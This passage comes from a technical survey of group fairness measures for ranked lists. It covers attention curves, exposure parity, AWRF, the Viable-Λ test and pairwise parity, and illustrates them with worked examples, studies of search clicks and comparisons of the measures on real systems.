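In a second phase with 16 other students, Joachims and colleagues secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. Students who saw the results in reverse looked at more of them, and the average rank of a clicked result rose from 2.66 to 4.03. Other students saw the top two results swapped. When independent judges rated the second result better than the first, students clicked only the first in 10 cases and only the second in 7. People apparently relied partly on rank and partly on their own judgment.

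Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, ran a similar experiment with 30 science students in Dublin, who answered computing questions using an imitation of Google that showed some lists in Google's order and others in reverse. The top position received 70% of first clicks when it held Google's top result, but 41% when it held Google's tenth. The last position received 2% when it held the tenth result and 10% when it held the top one. Another group of students ranked a sample of the results in shuffled order and largely agreed with Google, so the better results were recognisable.

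The two experiments suggest that the attention curve gets flatter when the top results are poor, because some users keep looking. A geometric curve that gives first place 41% would leave tenth place with 0.4%, far below the 10% in the reversed lists. Both studies are small and involve students looking up facts on the web, so neither gives a usable value of λ for recruiters or people on dating sites.

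Page design has also changed since then. In 2019, Sapiezynski and colleagues noted that Google sometimes displayed an answer directly on the results page. Google now often puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, there too. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked 900 US adults through 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, 18% of which produced a summary. Users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. On pages with a summary, they clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and ended their browsing session on 26%, compared with 16% on pages without one.

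Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. Many are questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the Pew data and found that the difference in clicks remained after they accounted for query length and wording and for differences between users. They make no causal claim, because the summaries weren't randomly assigned.

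Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment in which more than 1,000 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For some of them, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, and people who couldn't made 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen revise the reduction to 39.8% and report that links in the summaries received about 8% of all clicks.

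This is strong evidence that a summary changes how people use the list below it, but the summary's effect on representational parity is less clear. Parity measures use shares, so if every rank lost 38% of its clicks, each group's share would stay the same. The largest losses were at ranks 1 to 3, but those ranks tend to get the most clicks. The curve would become flatter only if they lost a larger proportion of their clicks than the ranks below. The sources cited in a summary also gain visibility that a measure of the ranked list doesn't count. An attention curve from before 2024, when Google introduced the summaries, may therefore be wrong for many current searches.

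### Objections to the test

Short lists almost always pass, because Sapiezynski and colleagues assume that users pay equal attention to every result in a list short enough to read in full. They cite Miller's law, the psychological finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory. If the target is the list's own average, equal attention makes each group's share match its target exactly, whatever the order, so a list of six applicants with three men above three women would pass.

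People who can read a whole list may still treat the places on it unequally. The students in the eye-tracking study looked unevenly at pages of ten results. In the hiring experiment by Sühr and colleagues, all ten workers were visible without scrolling, and moving women up still raised their share of first choices. A steeper curve would only partly fix the problem, because the tolerance is wide for short lists. With ten results and a target of 50%, one standard error is 16 percentage points, so any share from 34% to 66% passes.

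Another objection is that the default target comes from the company being audited. Suppose 400 of 1,000 qualified candidates are women, but the site ranks women so low that only 20 appear among the 100 results an auditor can see. The target would then be 20%, and a list that spread those 20 women evenly would pass. Sapiezynski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing an experimental Amazon hiring system that systematically ranked women below men.

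They use the company's results because national figures might provide a target for a simple search such as "nurse", but not for Android developers with three years of experience in Greenville, Alabama. They recommend first checking the company's data and scoring for direct discrimination. Chen and colleagues did this by posting résumés that differed only in gender, which appeared next to each other in the results. This check could reveal that a site penalises women for being women, but it could miss a site that penalises career breaks, which are more common among women.

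The test also uses a single average curve for all users. If half of recruiters read five résumés and half read fifty, a list can give women their target share of attention overall while the recruiters who read only five see mostly men. A more precise average would not reveal this. An auditor could test the list separately for users who stop early and users who read further, but that would require more data on how individuals behave.

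Finally, re-ordering the results may change how users look at them. An operator might measure λ, re-order the results to achieve parity under that curve, and find that λ has changed. In the Dublin experiment, putting the least relevant result first cut the top position's share of first clicks from 70% to 41%. If a site promoted less relevant members of a group to the top, those members might also get less attention than the site had planned. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest repeating the process, re-estimating the curve each time. They don't show that this would settle on a stable order, and an outside auditor couldn't do it, because only the operator can change the ranking.

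### From a test to a score

The Viable-Λ test gives a yes or no answer, which makes it awkward for comparing systems that all pass or all fail. Raj and Ekstrand turned it into a score, which they named attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF:

AWRF(L) = Δ(ε, p).

Here ε is the set of the groups' shares of attention in list L, p is the set of target shares, and Δ measures the distance between them. The score is 0 when every group has its target share, and larger scores are worse. With one protected group, Δ can be the absolute difference between its share and its target. In Yang and Stoyanovich's ranking of ten people by income, women have 44% of the attention under geometric weights with λ = 0.3. Against a target of 50%, the AWRF is 0.06. Under logarithmic weights, their share is 50.5% and the AWRF is 0.005.

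Raj and Ekstrand kept the membership probabilities, the adjustable weights and the choice of target. They dropped the tolerance and the search for a curve that would make the list fair, so whoever computes the score has to choose one curve in advance. This makes systems easier to compare, but people can easily adopt a conventional curve without checking whether it fits the users.

They recommend AWRF as the most generally useful measure of statistical parity in a single ranking, because it can handle several groups, uncertain membership, and different attention models and targets. They do not recommend a distance function, although the choice can change the score a great deal. The organisers of TREC's Fair Ranking Track, for example, used a version in which 1 is the best score. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) defines it as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another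 measure of the distance between two distributions. With base-2 logarithms, the income ranking would score about 0.997 under the geometric weights, which looks almost perfect even though women are six percentage points below their target.

To evaluate a system over many searches, Raj and Ekstrand suggest averaging the scores of its lists. This can give a very different result from combining the lists first, as Sapiezynski and colleagues did with the dating profiles. If women get 30% of the attention in one list and 70% in another, each list has an AWRF of 0.2 against a target of 50%, so the average is also 0.2. In the combined list, women get 50% of the attention and the AWRF is 0.

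The curve also has to fit the layout. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applies AWRF to items in a grid, where a model of someone reading down a single column may not describe how people browse. In a grid with five columns, for example, the sixth item in the system's order appears directly below the first.

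## What exposure and attention definitions each require of a ranker

AWRF and the Viable-Λ test compare a group's share of attention with a target share, while Singh and Joachims compare the average exposure of two groups. These are the same condition under matching assumptions, although researchers usually list them as separate measures. Their practical differences come from differences in those assumptions.

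### When equal exposure and attention parity coincide

Suppose a list has N items, n₁ from one group and n₂ from the other. Each rank has a fixed weight, S is the sum of all the weights, and E₁ and E₂ are the total weights of the ranks that each group holds. Equal average exposure means that E₁/n₁ = E₂/n₂. Attention-share parity, with the list's own composition as the target, means that E₁/S = n₁/N. Each implies the other:

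If E₁/n₁ = E₂/n₂, both ratios equal (E₁ + E₂)/(n₁ + n₂) = S/N, so E₁/S = n₁/N.

If E₁/S = n₁/N, then E₂/S = n₂/N, because each pair of shares adds up to 1, so E₁/n₁ = S/N = E₂/n₂.

The first line uses the fact that adding the numerators and denominators of two equal fractions gives the same fraction, as 2/4 and 3/6 give 5/10. The argument works for any number of groups. It also works for a ranking policy, with E₁ and E₂ as averages over the lists the policy can return, because S is the same for every order. Under the cascade model, S depends on the order, so the result holds only if one averages the exposures before calculating the share.

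Away from parity, the two measures differ by a multiplier. If s is the first group's share of exposure and p its share of the list, then

E₁/n₁ − E₂/n₂ = (s − p) · S/(N · p · (1 − p)).

The two measures therefore always agree on which list is further from parity when the lists have the same length and composition, but they can disagree when the composition varies. A five-point shortfall in a group's share produces an exposure gap 2.8 times as large when the group makes up 10% of the list as when it makes up half.

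Some exposure and attention definitions overlap despite their different terms. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) calls the average weight per group member "mean attention" and divides the lowest group's value by the highest group's. This ratio is 1 exactly when every group's share of exposure equals its share of the list.

### What a ranker has to know and do

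The proof requires both measures to use the same weights. In practice, equal exposure is usually measured with logarithmic weights, and the Viable-Λ test with a curve that the auditor tries to match to users. This difference is more habit than principle, since Singh and Joachims also define a position's weight by user behavior, as the fraction of users who examine it, and suggest estimating it with an experiment. *Equity of Attention* likewise says that the weights depend on the platform and could be estimated from past clicks. More recently, *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) describes exposure as a level set for each position from expected attention or click probability, and *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) holds that an item's exposure should generally correspond to the attention it receives. To follow these definitions, a ranker has to estimate its users' attention and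 repeat the estimate when the page or the users change. A standard formula requires no user data, but parity then holds only for users who behave as the formula assumes.

The target share matters as much as the weights. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, divide each group's exposure by its size in the candidate population, including people who never reach the list. The proof still holds if the target share also comes from that population, but it fails if one measure uses the population and the other uses the list. Suppose a site shows five women and five men from a pool of 30 women and 70 men, and each group gets half of the exposure. This is parity relative to the list, but women get 2.3 times as much exposure per person as men when exposure is divided by each group's size in the pool.

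Raj and Ekstrand restate Singh and Joachims's constraint as a ratio of the groups' total exposures, which introduces another target. Like the disparity term of Diaz and colleagues, their version is best when the totals are equal, whatever the sizes of the groups. A ranker cannot always make the totals equal. On a list of eight men and two women, the women get only 36% of the exposure under logarithmic weights even if they hold first and second place.

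A target based on the pool also requires the ranker to have data on who was left out. A re-ranker can't promote someone the search never retrieved, so being left out can matter more than the order. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cites earlier work which found that exposure depends more on getting into the candidate set than on rank within it, and that fairness-aware re-ranking is unlikely to undo a bias at that first stage.

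Counting rules apply to each list separately, so the ranker can return one fixed order for each search. Equal exposure applies to a policy, so the ranker normally has to randomise. The linear program described earlier finds the probabilities, but the results of a small number of searches can still differ from them by chance. If a policy puts a woman first with probability 0.5, there is about a 17% chance that women will be first in three or fewer of ten searches.

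*Equity of Attention* avoids this by keeping a running account, so the system must recognise the same person across searches and store each person's totals of attention and relevance. Unlike every other definition here, it needs no group labels. Newcomers start with both totals at zero, which places them between people who have had too little attention for their relevance and people who have had too much. An operator can also keep one account for a whole brand or company, but larger organisations then get more exposure, and *Equity of Attention* leaves the fairness of that as a policy question.

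A ranker can keep this account in units of income instead of exposure. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) describes systems that accumulate either one, and argues that exposure alone can be a poor proxy for what the people ranked gain from it. To track income, the ranker would also need data on what happened after the user looked.

A definition that applies to a single list must allow some deviation from exact parity, because positions can't be split and their weights rarely divide evenly between groups. LinkedIn's rule allows only for rounding, FA\*IR allows any shortfall that random selection at the target proportion could plausibly produce, and the Viable-Λ test usually allows one standard error in either direction. Singh and Joachims can require exact equality only because their definition applies to an average over many orderings.

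Finally, some of the definitions need relevance scores to decide what is fair, whereas parity needs them only to find the most useful list that satisfies it. The disparate treatment constraint and equity of attention depend on the size of the differences between scores, so knowing the right order isn't enough. The scores are also estimates, and *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) points out that they may come from the ranking model itself. In that case, a fairness check that uses them inherits the model's bias.

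| Definition | Applies to | The ranker must know | The ranker must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum counts (FA\*IR, LinkedIn) | Each list | Group labels, target share | Move a group member up when a count falls short |
| Equal average exposure | A policy | Group labels, position weights | Randomise the order |
| Disparate treatment and impact | A policy | The same, plus relevance scores | Randomise the order |
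| Equity of attention | A sequence of lists | Position weights, relevance scores, each person's totals | Keep a running account and vary the order |
| Attention-share parity | A list, or several combined | Group labels or probabilities, target share, how its users look | Re-measure attention and re-rank when users or the layout change |

### One list under every definition

Consider ten candidates in this order, where W is a woman and M a man:

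W M M M M M W W W W

Half of the list is female and the target is one half, so the choice of target causes no disagreement. For the definitions that need relevance, suppose the ten candidates are listed in order of their relevance scores, which run 0.90, 0.89 and so on down to 0.81. The weights in the table are logarithmic, or geometric where it gives a stopping probability λ.

| Definition | Result | Verdict |
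|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR minimum counts | 1 woman in the first 6, minimum 1 | Passes |
| LinkedIn's two-sided rule | 1 woman in the first 4, minimum 2 | Fails |
| rND, counted at every rank | 0.61, where 1 is the worst | No pass mark |
| Equal average exposure | Women 0.448, men 0.461 (women's share 0.493) | Narrowly misses |
| Disparate treatment | Women have 1.006 times the men's exposure per unit of relevance | Narrowly misses, in women's favour |
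| Disparate impact | Women have 0.990 times the men's expected clicks per unit of relevance | Narrowly misses |
| Equity of attention, after one search | Unfairness of 0.31 | Fails |
| Attention share, λ = 0.1 | 0.434 | Women below target |
| Attention share, λ = 0.5 | 0.515 | Women above target |
| Attention share, λ = 0.6 | 0.604 | Women above target |
| Viable-Λ, tolerance 0.158 | Passes unless first place takes more than about two thirds of attention | Almost always passes |

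The two counting rules give different results because FA\*IR allows for shortfalls due to chance and LinkedIn's rule does not. FA\*IR requires only one woman in the first six places. The list fails LinkedIn's rule at every rank from 4 to 8.

The rND score depends heavily on which cut-offs are used. In the original version, a list of ten has only one cut-off, at the end, where women have exactly their target share. The gap there is zero, and the formula divides it by the largest possible gap, which is also zero. Raj and Ekstrand found a related problem in real data, where the prefix measures treated any list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair. The score of 0.61 uses a version described by Schumacher and colleagues, which allows a cut-off at every rank and discounts rank k by log₂(k+1). The best score is still 0, but no order of five men and five women can score below 0.39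 on this version.

Under logarithmic weights, women have 49% of the exposure despite holding only one of the first six places. First place provides 22 percentage points and the last four places provide the other 27, so the result depends on the assumption that ranks 7 to 10 get a good deal of attention. With λ = 0.5, the women's total share is similar, but the woman in first place gets 50% of all the attention and the other four women share 1.5%. Both results are near parity for the group, but four of the five women get much less attention with λ = 0.5.

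Women's share starts near one half when λ is close to 0. As λ rises, the last four places lose attention faster than first place gains it, so women's share falls, reaching a minimum of 39% when λ is about 0.24. It then climbs back to one half at about 0.48 and keeps rising. To know which group the list favours, an operator therefore has to find out whether users look at more or fewer than about two results on average.

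The Viable-Λ tolerance of one standard error allows shares between 34% and 66%, which covers most of this range. No geometric curve makes the list unfair to women, and only a very steep one makes it unfair to men. FA\*IR would pass the list even then, because its test doesn't check for over-representation. The Viable-Λ result depends on the curve being geometric, though. If recruiters read the first six profiles equally carefully and ignore the rest, women get 17% of the attention, far below the 34% minimum. That behaviour is plausible, since only the first five or six results were visible without scrolling in the eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues.

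The definitions that use relevance change the target only slightly, but enough to reverse a close verdict. Women have 49.1% of the total relevance, so their 49.3% of exposure is slightly too much under the disparate treatment constraint but slightly too little under parity. Disparate impact gives more weight to exposure for the more relevant women, but the men's exposure is still slightly higher on this measure. Equity of attention gives the harshest result because it compares individuals. The first woman has more than twice her proportionate share, and most of the others have too little. Adding up each group's attention and relevance before comparing them would reduce the score from 0.31 to 0.003.

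### Repairing the list

A ranker that follows one definition can move further from another. LinkedIn's greedy algorithm would turn the list into W M M W M W M W M W, which satisfies the algorithm's required counts. Under logarithmic weights, this change raises women's share of exposure from 49.3% to 52.6%, which is further from equal. Geometric weights with λ = 0.5 also move it further, from 51.5% to 58.4%. The share moves closer to equal only under the flatter geometric curve with λ = 0.1, where it rises from 43.4% to 48.9%.

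Several policies can equalize exposure. One shows the original list 78% of the time and LinkedIn's version 22% of the time, which brings women's average share to exactly half under logarithmic weights, but to 53% with λ = 0.5. Another shows the original list half the time and, the other half, the same list with men and women swapped, M W W W W W M M M M. Each rank then goes to a woman half the time, so women's average share is half under any set of position weights.

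A group gets its target share under every possible set of weights only if its chance of holding each rank equals the target. No single list with definite group labels can meet this condition unless everyone on it belongs to one group. Sapiezynski and colleagues make a similar observation about a ranker that shuffles at random. Its lists, taken together, approach the right proportion at every rank, so they pass whatever curve is used. The coin toss meets the condition without shuffling everyone, and it keeps the best candidates in each group ahead of the others.

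With the relevance scores above, the coin toss reduces discounted cumulative gain by 0.27% on average, compared with 0.02% for the policy that relies on logarithmic weights. Both losses are tiny because the candidates' scores are nearly equal. The coin toss's guarantee holds only if attention depends on rank alone, so it does not extend to the cascade model. It also does not prevent a recruiter who runs one search from seeing only one woman, or only one man, in the first six places.

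Equity of attention requires even more variation. Rotating ten equally relevant candidates through every rank would satisfy it under any position weights, but if their relevance scores differ, the ranker needs the weights to give each person the right amount of attention.

### When users or the page change and the ranking does not

The measured fairness of the same order can also depend on how a site displays it. Suppose the site shows the ten candidates in a grid with five columns, so that the top row is W M M M M and the bottom row is M W W W W, but a phone fits only three columns and two rows. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* distinguishes two ways of adapting the grid. The site can cut off the end of each row, which leaves W M M above M W W, or re-wrap the list, which puts W M M above M M M. Women hold three of the six visible places if the rows are cut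 off and one if the list is re-wrapped. With logarithmic weights applied to the visible places in reading order, women's share of the total weight is 53% in the first layout and 30% in the second.

Attention may also not follow reading order. The paper reviews eye-tracking studies which found that people often skip whole rows of a grid, that their attention declines more slowly than in a vertical list, and that in image search they favour the middle of the grid. On the desktop version, a preference for the middle would mean less attention for the woman in the top left corner. A ranker designed for attention-share parity would therefore need a separate estimate of attention, and possibly a separate order, for each layout.

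Responsibility is fairly clear in this case because the operator chose the layout, but it is less clear when users change their habits on their own. Suppose recruiters begin to read further down the list, so that λ, their probability of stopping after each profile, falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Women's share of attention then drops from 52% to 40%. If the standard allows a gap of five points, the list goes from fair to unfair, although neither the order nor the page has changed.

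One view is that a ranker should be judged only on the order it produces, because the operator controls that order but not where people look. With a rule based on counts, or on weights fixed in advance, the operator knows beforehand what will pass, and an auditor can check it from the list alone. Such a rule also keeps users' prejudices separate from what the ranker does. Singh and Joachims take this position on one point when they set aside the possibility that biased employers caused the small gap in relevance between their six applicants.

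But fixed weights replace real users with an assumed one, and the choice of that assumed user can determine whether a ranking is judged fair, as in the example of the ten candidates. There is also some precedent for holding rankers responsible for exposure as well as order. Singh and Joachims cite the European Union's antitrust fine on Google as a legal dispute over how to allocate exposure. In their view, ranking systems have a responsibility to the items they rank as well as to their users.

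Sapiezynski and colleagues argue for judging the ranker and its users together. They draw on Green and Chen's work on software that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, which argues that researchers should study how judges use the estimates as well as whether the estimates are biased. By the same argument, a job candidate loses the same opportunity whether the order or the recruiters' habits are to blame. Position bias is well known, and a large operator can measure it on its own site. If an operator knows that most recruiters stop after six profiles and still puts five men among those six, it can't plausibly attribute the result to the recruiters.

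The attention curve, however, describes how far users read but not whom they skip along the way. Suppose women hold positions worth half of the attention, but recruiters pass over every second woman without reading her profile. Women then get one third of the attention that recruiters give, and the Viable-Λ test doesn't detect it. To bring women back to half, the ranker would have to give them positions worth two thirds. The dating service in the earlier case study may have done something like this for Black users. Some people would call such a correction fair, while others would object that it disadvantages the men on the list to make up for the recruiters' prejudice.

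Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a fact about a system, such as a systematic deviation from a target, and "fairness" for a moral or legal judgment about it. Whether women get 40% of the attention is a question of fact, and answering it requires data on both the ranker and its users. Who should correct a shortfall is a separate question, which depends on what each party controls and could have foreseen. So the operator is responsible for the order and the layout, and for checking from time to time whether attention has changed. It would be unreasonable to blame the operator for a change in users' habits before it had a chance to notice, but less so the longer the operator goes without checking.

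Sapiezynski and colleagues propose such a cycle of measuring and re-ranking for operators. But under their test, an auditor without user data can rarely fail a list, so operators have little reason to share their measurements. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof by requiring the operator to show that its list meets the target under the attention it has measured. An operator that can't or won't measure attention could instead give each group its target share of every rank over many searches, as with the coin toss.

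## How the measures compare in proofs and on data (2020–2023)

A ranker that gives each group its target share of every rank, over many searches, achieves parity under any position weights. Most rankers fall short of that, but Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021) prove in *Measuring Group Advantage* that, under certain assumptions, doing well on one parity measure still means doing well on the others. Raj and Ekstrand (2022) applied a wider set of measures to real search and recommendation systems and found that which system was fairer often depended on the measure.

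### Pairwise parity

Besides prefix and exposure measures, the proof covers pairwise parity, which looks at how often a member of one group ranks above a member of the other. Take every possible pair of one woman and one man from the same list. Pairwise parity holds if the woman ranks higher in half of these pairs. The score is

(pairs with the woman higher − pairs with the man higher) / (number of women × number of men).

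The score runs from −1, when every man ranks above every woman, to 1, when every woman ranks above every man. The earlier list of ten candidates has one woman in first place and four in the last four places, so the woman ranks higher in only 5 of the 25 pairs of a woman and a man. The list scores −0.6, although the two groups had almost equal exposure under logarithmic weights.

The score also has a simple interpretation in terms of average ranks. On a list of N people, it equals

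2 · (men's average rank − women's average rank) / N.

In the list of ten, the women's average rank is 7 and the men's is 4, which again gives −0.6. Pairwise parity is therefore the same as equal average exposure under weights that fall by the same amount at every rank. Moving a woman from second place to first changes the score as much as moving her from 100th to 99th.

This makes pairwise parity a poor measure of who gets seen. Suppose men hold the first 25 and the last 25 places on a list of 100, and women hold the 50 in between. Both groups have an average rank of 50.5, so the score is 0, which means perfect parity. But a recruiter who reads only the first 25 profiles sees no women. The women get 43% of the exposure under logarithmic weights and 7% under geometric weights with a stopping probability of 0.1.

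Another family of pairwise measures compares the ranker's accuracy for each group. These measures count only pairs in which one item is more relevant than the other, and they test whether the ranker puts the more relevant item first equally often for both groups. A list can therefore satisfy them without representational parity.

### When the measures share an optimum

Kuhlman and colleagues analyse ranking policies instead of single lists. They describe the protected group's position with a number called its advantage, which is 0 when the group is at a complete disadvantage and 1 when it has a total advantage. The neutral value is the group's share of the list, p. Let q(i) be the chance that a member of the group holds rank i. The proof rests on two assumptions:

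- If the advantage is above p, the group's chances never rise as one goes down the list: q(1) ≥ q(2) ≥ … ≥ q(N).
- If the advantage is below p, the group's chances never fall: q(1) ≤ q(2) ≤ … ≤ q(N).

At exactly p, both conditions apply, so the group has the same chance of holding every rank.

Under these assumptions, rND, rKL, rRD, the exposure gap and the unsigned pairwise score all reach their minimum of 0 at the neutral value. There, the group's expected share of every prefix is p, its average exposure equals that of everyone else, and neither group tends to rank higher. If the group has any advantage, its chance of holding a given rank starts above p at the top of the list and declines further down. Its expected share of every prefix short of the whole list is then above p, so the prefix measures are positive. Its average exposure is also higher than everyone else's, because the ranks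 where it does best have the largest weights. The same argument works in reverse for a disadvantage.

The exposure formula in the printed proof mistakenly multiplies each position weight by the rank. With the paper's weights of 1/k, this would give every candidate an exposure of 1 regardless of the ranking. Removing the extra factor repairs the argument for the shared optimum.

LinkedIn's skew measure has a different optimum. It becomes negative when a group falls below its target, so minimising it would push the group out of the top ranks altogether.

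A second theorem shows that rND, rKL, rRD and the exposure gap all rise or fall together as the group's advantage changes. Kuhlman and colleagues conclude that improving a ranker on one of these measures improves it on the others. They left the pairwise score out of this proof because it changes in jumps, but it followed the same pattern in their simulations.

### A minority in last place

The measures can rate the same rankings as perfectly fair and still give different scores to all other rankings. Kuhlman and colleagues simulated rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the list, and scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1. When a 20% minority was at a total disadvantage, most of the measures gave only about 0.5, while the pairwise measure gave 1.

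A list of 20 women and 80 men shows the cause. The women's share of the top ten is 20 percentage points below target if they are all ranked last, but 80 points above if they are all ranked first. rND divides by the largest total gap that any order could produce, which comes from putting the women first, so putting them last gets only half the score of putting them first. The next table uses logarithmic weights for the exposure measures and cut-offs at every tenth rank for rND and rKL.

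| Measure (0 is parity) | All 20 women last | All 20 women first |
|---|---|---|
| rND | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| rKL | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Women's share of exposure minus 20% | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Women's average exposure minus men's | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Pairwise score | −1 | +1 |

An auditor who saw women 5 points short of their target share of exposure might think the list close to fair, even though the women were all at the bottom. The pairwise score makes this obvious, so Kuhlman and colleagues recommend it for measuring bias, particularly against a minority. They consider rND, rKL, exposure and pairwise measures equivalent for an operator who intends to remove the bias entirely.

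### Testing the assumptions on football rankings

Kuhlman and colleagues devised a test of whether real rankings meet the assumptions. It calculates how often the protected group holds each rank across a set of rankings, finds the steadily rising or falling curve that best fits those frequencies, and uses a chi-square test to check whether the differences from the curve could be due to chance.

Researchers applied a fairness test to rankings from fantasy football, a game in which players score points from the performances of real athletes. In each of the first 15 weeks of the 2019 season, about 90 experts ranked their top ten quarterbacks. The researchers treated quarterbacks from one of the league's two conferences as the protected group. The rankings passed the test in 10 of the 15 weeks.

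This support is modest because the test assumes a steady trend unless the data contradict it, so a small sample can pass for lack of evidence. The experts were also ranking the same athletes. If nearly all of them put one quarterback first and a player from the other conference second, the frequencies would jump back and forth with no steady trend. The same could happen in hiring when many recruiters' searches return the same few strong candidates. For data that fail the test, Kuhlman and colleagues advise computing all the measures and looking closely at unusual cases.

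### Ordering real systems

Raj and Ekstrand asked whether the measures put real systems in the same order of fairness. Their data came from book recommendations on GoodReads, with women authors as the protected group, and from TREC's academic search tasks, which grouped authors by their countries' economic development.

| Experiment | Systems | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| GoodReads recommendations | 4 | 5,000 |
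| TREC 2019, re-ranking | 14 | 500 |
| TREC 2020, re-ranking | 23 | 195 |
| TREC 2020, retrieval | 5 | 189 |

For each pair of measures, they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two measures order the systems identically and −1 when the orders are opposite. They found no clear consensus, and measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. The most consistent pair was expected exposure loss (the squared distance from the relevance-based target of Diaz and colleagues) and AWRF with a target of equal shares. Their correlation was positive in all four experiments and comparatively high in three.

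*Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, the version Raj and Ekstrand published in July 2022, again reports frequent disagreement, but the most consistent pair changed to AWRF and a score based on FA\*IR. This score is the probability that random selection at the target share would have produced no more protected members than the prefix has, averaged over all prefixes of the list.

The change is unsurprising because some experiments had so few systems. With four systems, two unrelated measures would have a positive correlation 38% of the time, and swapping one pair of systems changes tau by 1/3. There were also many pairs of measures, so one could easily stand out by chance. The finding that the measures generally disagree is better supported than either version's choice of the best pair.

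The researchers also dropped the prefix measures from the comparison on real data because too many authors had no group label. To set its scale, rND needs the worst possible order, which normally puts every protected item last. Nobody can construct that order without knowing which items are protected. Exposure measures are easier to use with missing labels because a researcher can count unlabelled items when assigning position weights and then ignore them, or treat "unknown" as a separate group. The resulting shares may still be wrong, since neither option reveals which group the unlabelled authors belong to.

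Ratios fail when a group is nearly or completely absent. If a list contains no items from the unprotected group, the ratio of the protected group's exposure to the unprotected group's has a zero denominator. Singh and Joachims's disparate impact ratio also fails when the unprotected group's retrieved items have no relevance. Raj and Ekstrand used smoothed logarithms of the ratios to avoid infinite values, but the disparate impact version remained highly sensitive to the choice of attention curve. Almost every measure was sensitive to the stopping probability.

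Raj and Ekstrand favour measures that can handle several groups and uncertain group membership, such as AWRF for single lists. For parity over many lists, they suggest the disparity term of expected exposure, although it is suitable only when the target is equal total exposure across groups. When relevance should count, they recommend expected exposure loss and its relevance term, or inequity of amortised attention if relevance judgments are sparse.

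### How both findings can be true

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing measures with different goals. The theorems cover only parity measures that share a target. Raj and Ekstrand also included measures that tie exposure to relevance, and they computed AWRF with two targets, equal shares and the group's share of the full data set. In the TREC 2020 data, the protected group made up about 15% of the items. With that share as the target, a system that gave the group 15% of the attention would score perfectly on AWRF. With equal shares as the target, the same system would score worse than one that gave the group 30%.

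The result also depends on when the averaging is done. The theorems are about the distance between the averaged rankings and parity. For single-list measures such as AWRF, Raj and Ekstrand instead score each list and then average the scores, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

Even with one target and one way of averaging, the assumptions exclude most cases that a practitioner has to compare. A single list with definite group labels satisfies them only if one group holds all the top places and the other holds all the bottom places. The list of ten candidates does not meet this condition, so it can have nearly equal exposure and a pairwise score of −0.6.

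The second theorem also needs a condition that the assumptions do not supply. For the measures to move together, a growing advantage must raise the group's share of every prefix. The assumptions restrict how the group's chances change from one rank to the next, but not how they change as its advantage grows. An example is a pair of policies for ranking two women and two men, both of which favour the women and satisfy the stated assumptions.

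| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a woman at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100%, 40%, 40%, 20% | 80%, 80%, 30%, 10% |
| Women's share of the top 2 | 70% | 80% |
| Women's share of exposure (logarithmic) | 60% | 58% |
| Pairwise score | +0.60 | +0.65 |

Replacing policy B with policy A would bring the ranking closer to parity in the top two places and in the pairwise score, but further from parity in exposure. Real systems often differ in this way, since one system may favour a group in first place and another may favour it slightly lower down.

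Kuhlman and colleagues' advice that "optimizing for one optimizes for all" is sound for an operator who can make the group's chance of holding each rank equal the target, but it is little help in choosing between two systems that both miss the target.

### Thirteen properties

Schumacher and colleagues listed thirteen properties that a group fairness measure might have and checked eleven measures against them. The measures were rND, rRD, rKL, AWRF, pairwise parity, and the difference and ratio versions of Singh and Joachims's three constraints. Some properties apply only when the list contains the whole population, such as all the applicants for a job, and others only when it contains a small part of it. The table gives the results for five of the properties.

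| Property | Prefix measures | Exposure measures | AWRF | Pairwise parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows which group is disadvantaged | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has the same extremes at any list length | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has the same extremes for any group sizes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Penalises both groups' exclusion equally | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gives changes near the top more effect | No | Yes | No | No |

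List length affects comparisons between searches that return different numbers of people. If half of the candidates are women and they fill the bottom half of the ranking, the difference in average exposure under logarithmic weights is 0.27 on a list of 10, 0.10 on a list of 100 and 0.04 on a list of 1,000. The longest list looks almost fair by this measure, even though the women are in the worst possible positions in all three.

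Group sizes have a similar effect. On a list of 100 with all the women last, the difference is 0.07 with 20 women, 0.10 with 50 and 0.18 with 80. Ranking a small group last therefore looks less serious than ranking a large one last. Schumacher and colleagues found this pattern in every measure they plotted except rRD, and they share Kuhlman and colleagues' concern that it could hide discrimination against minorities.

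Pairwise parity satisfies seven of the eight properties that apply to it. The prefix measures and AWRF satisfy only one, the requirement that scores stay within fixed limits. This tally makes AWRF look worse than it is, because several of the properties suit a measure of advantage better than a measure of distance from parity. For example, one property requires the score to improve whenever a woman swaps places with an equally relevant man above her. If women already have more than their target share, such a swap moves the list further from parity, so a distance measure should give it a worse score.

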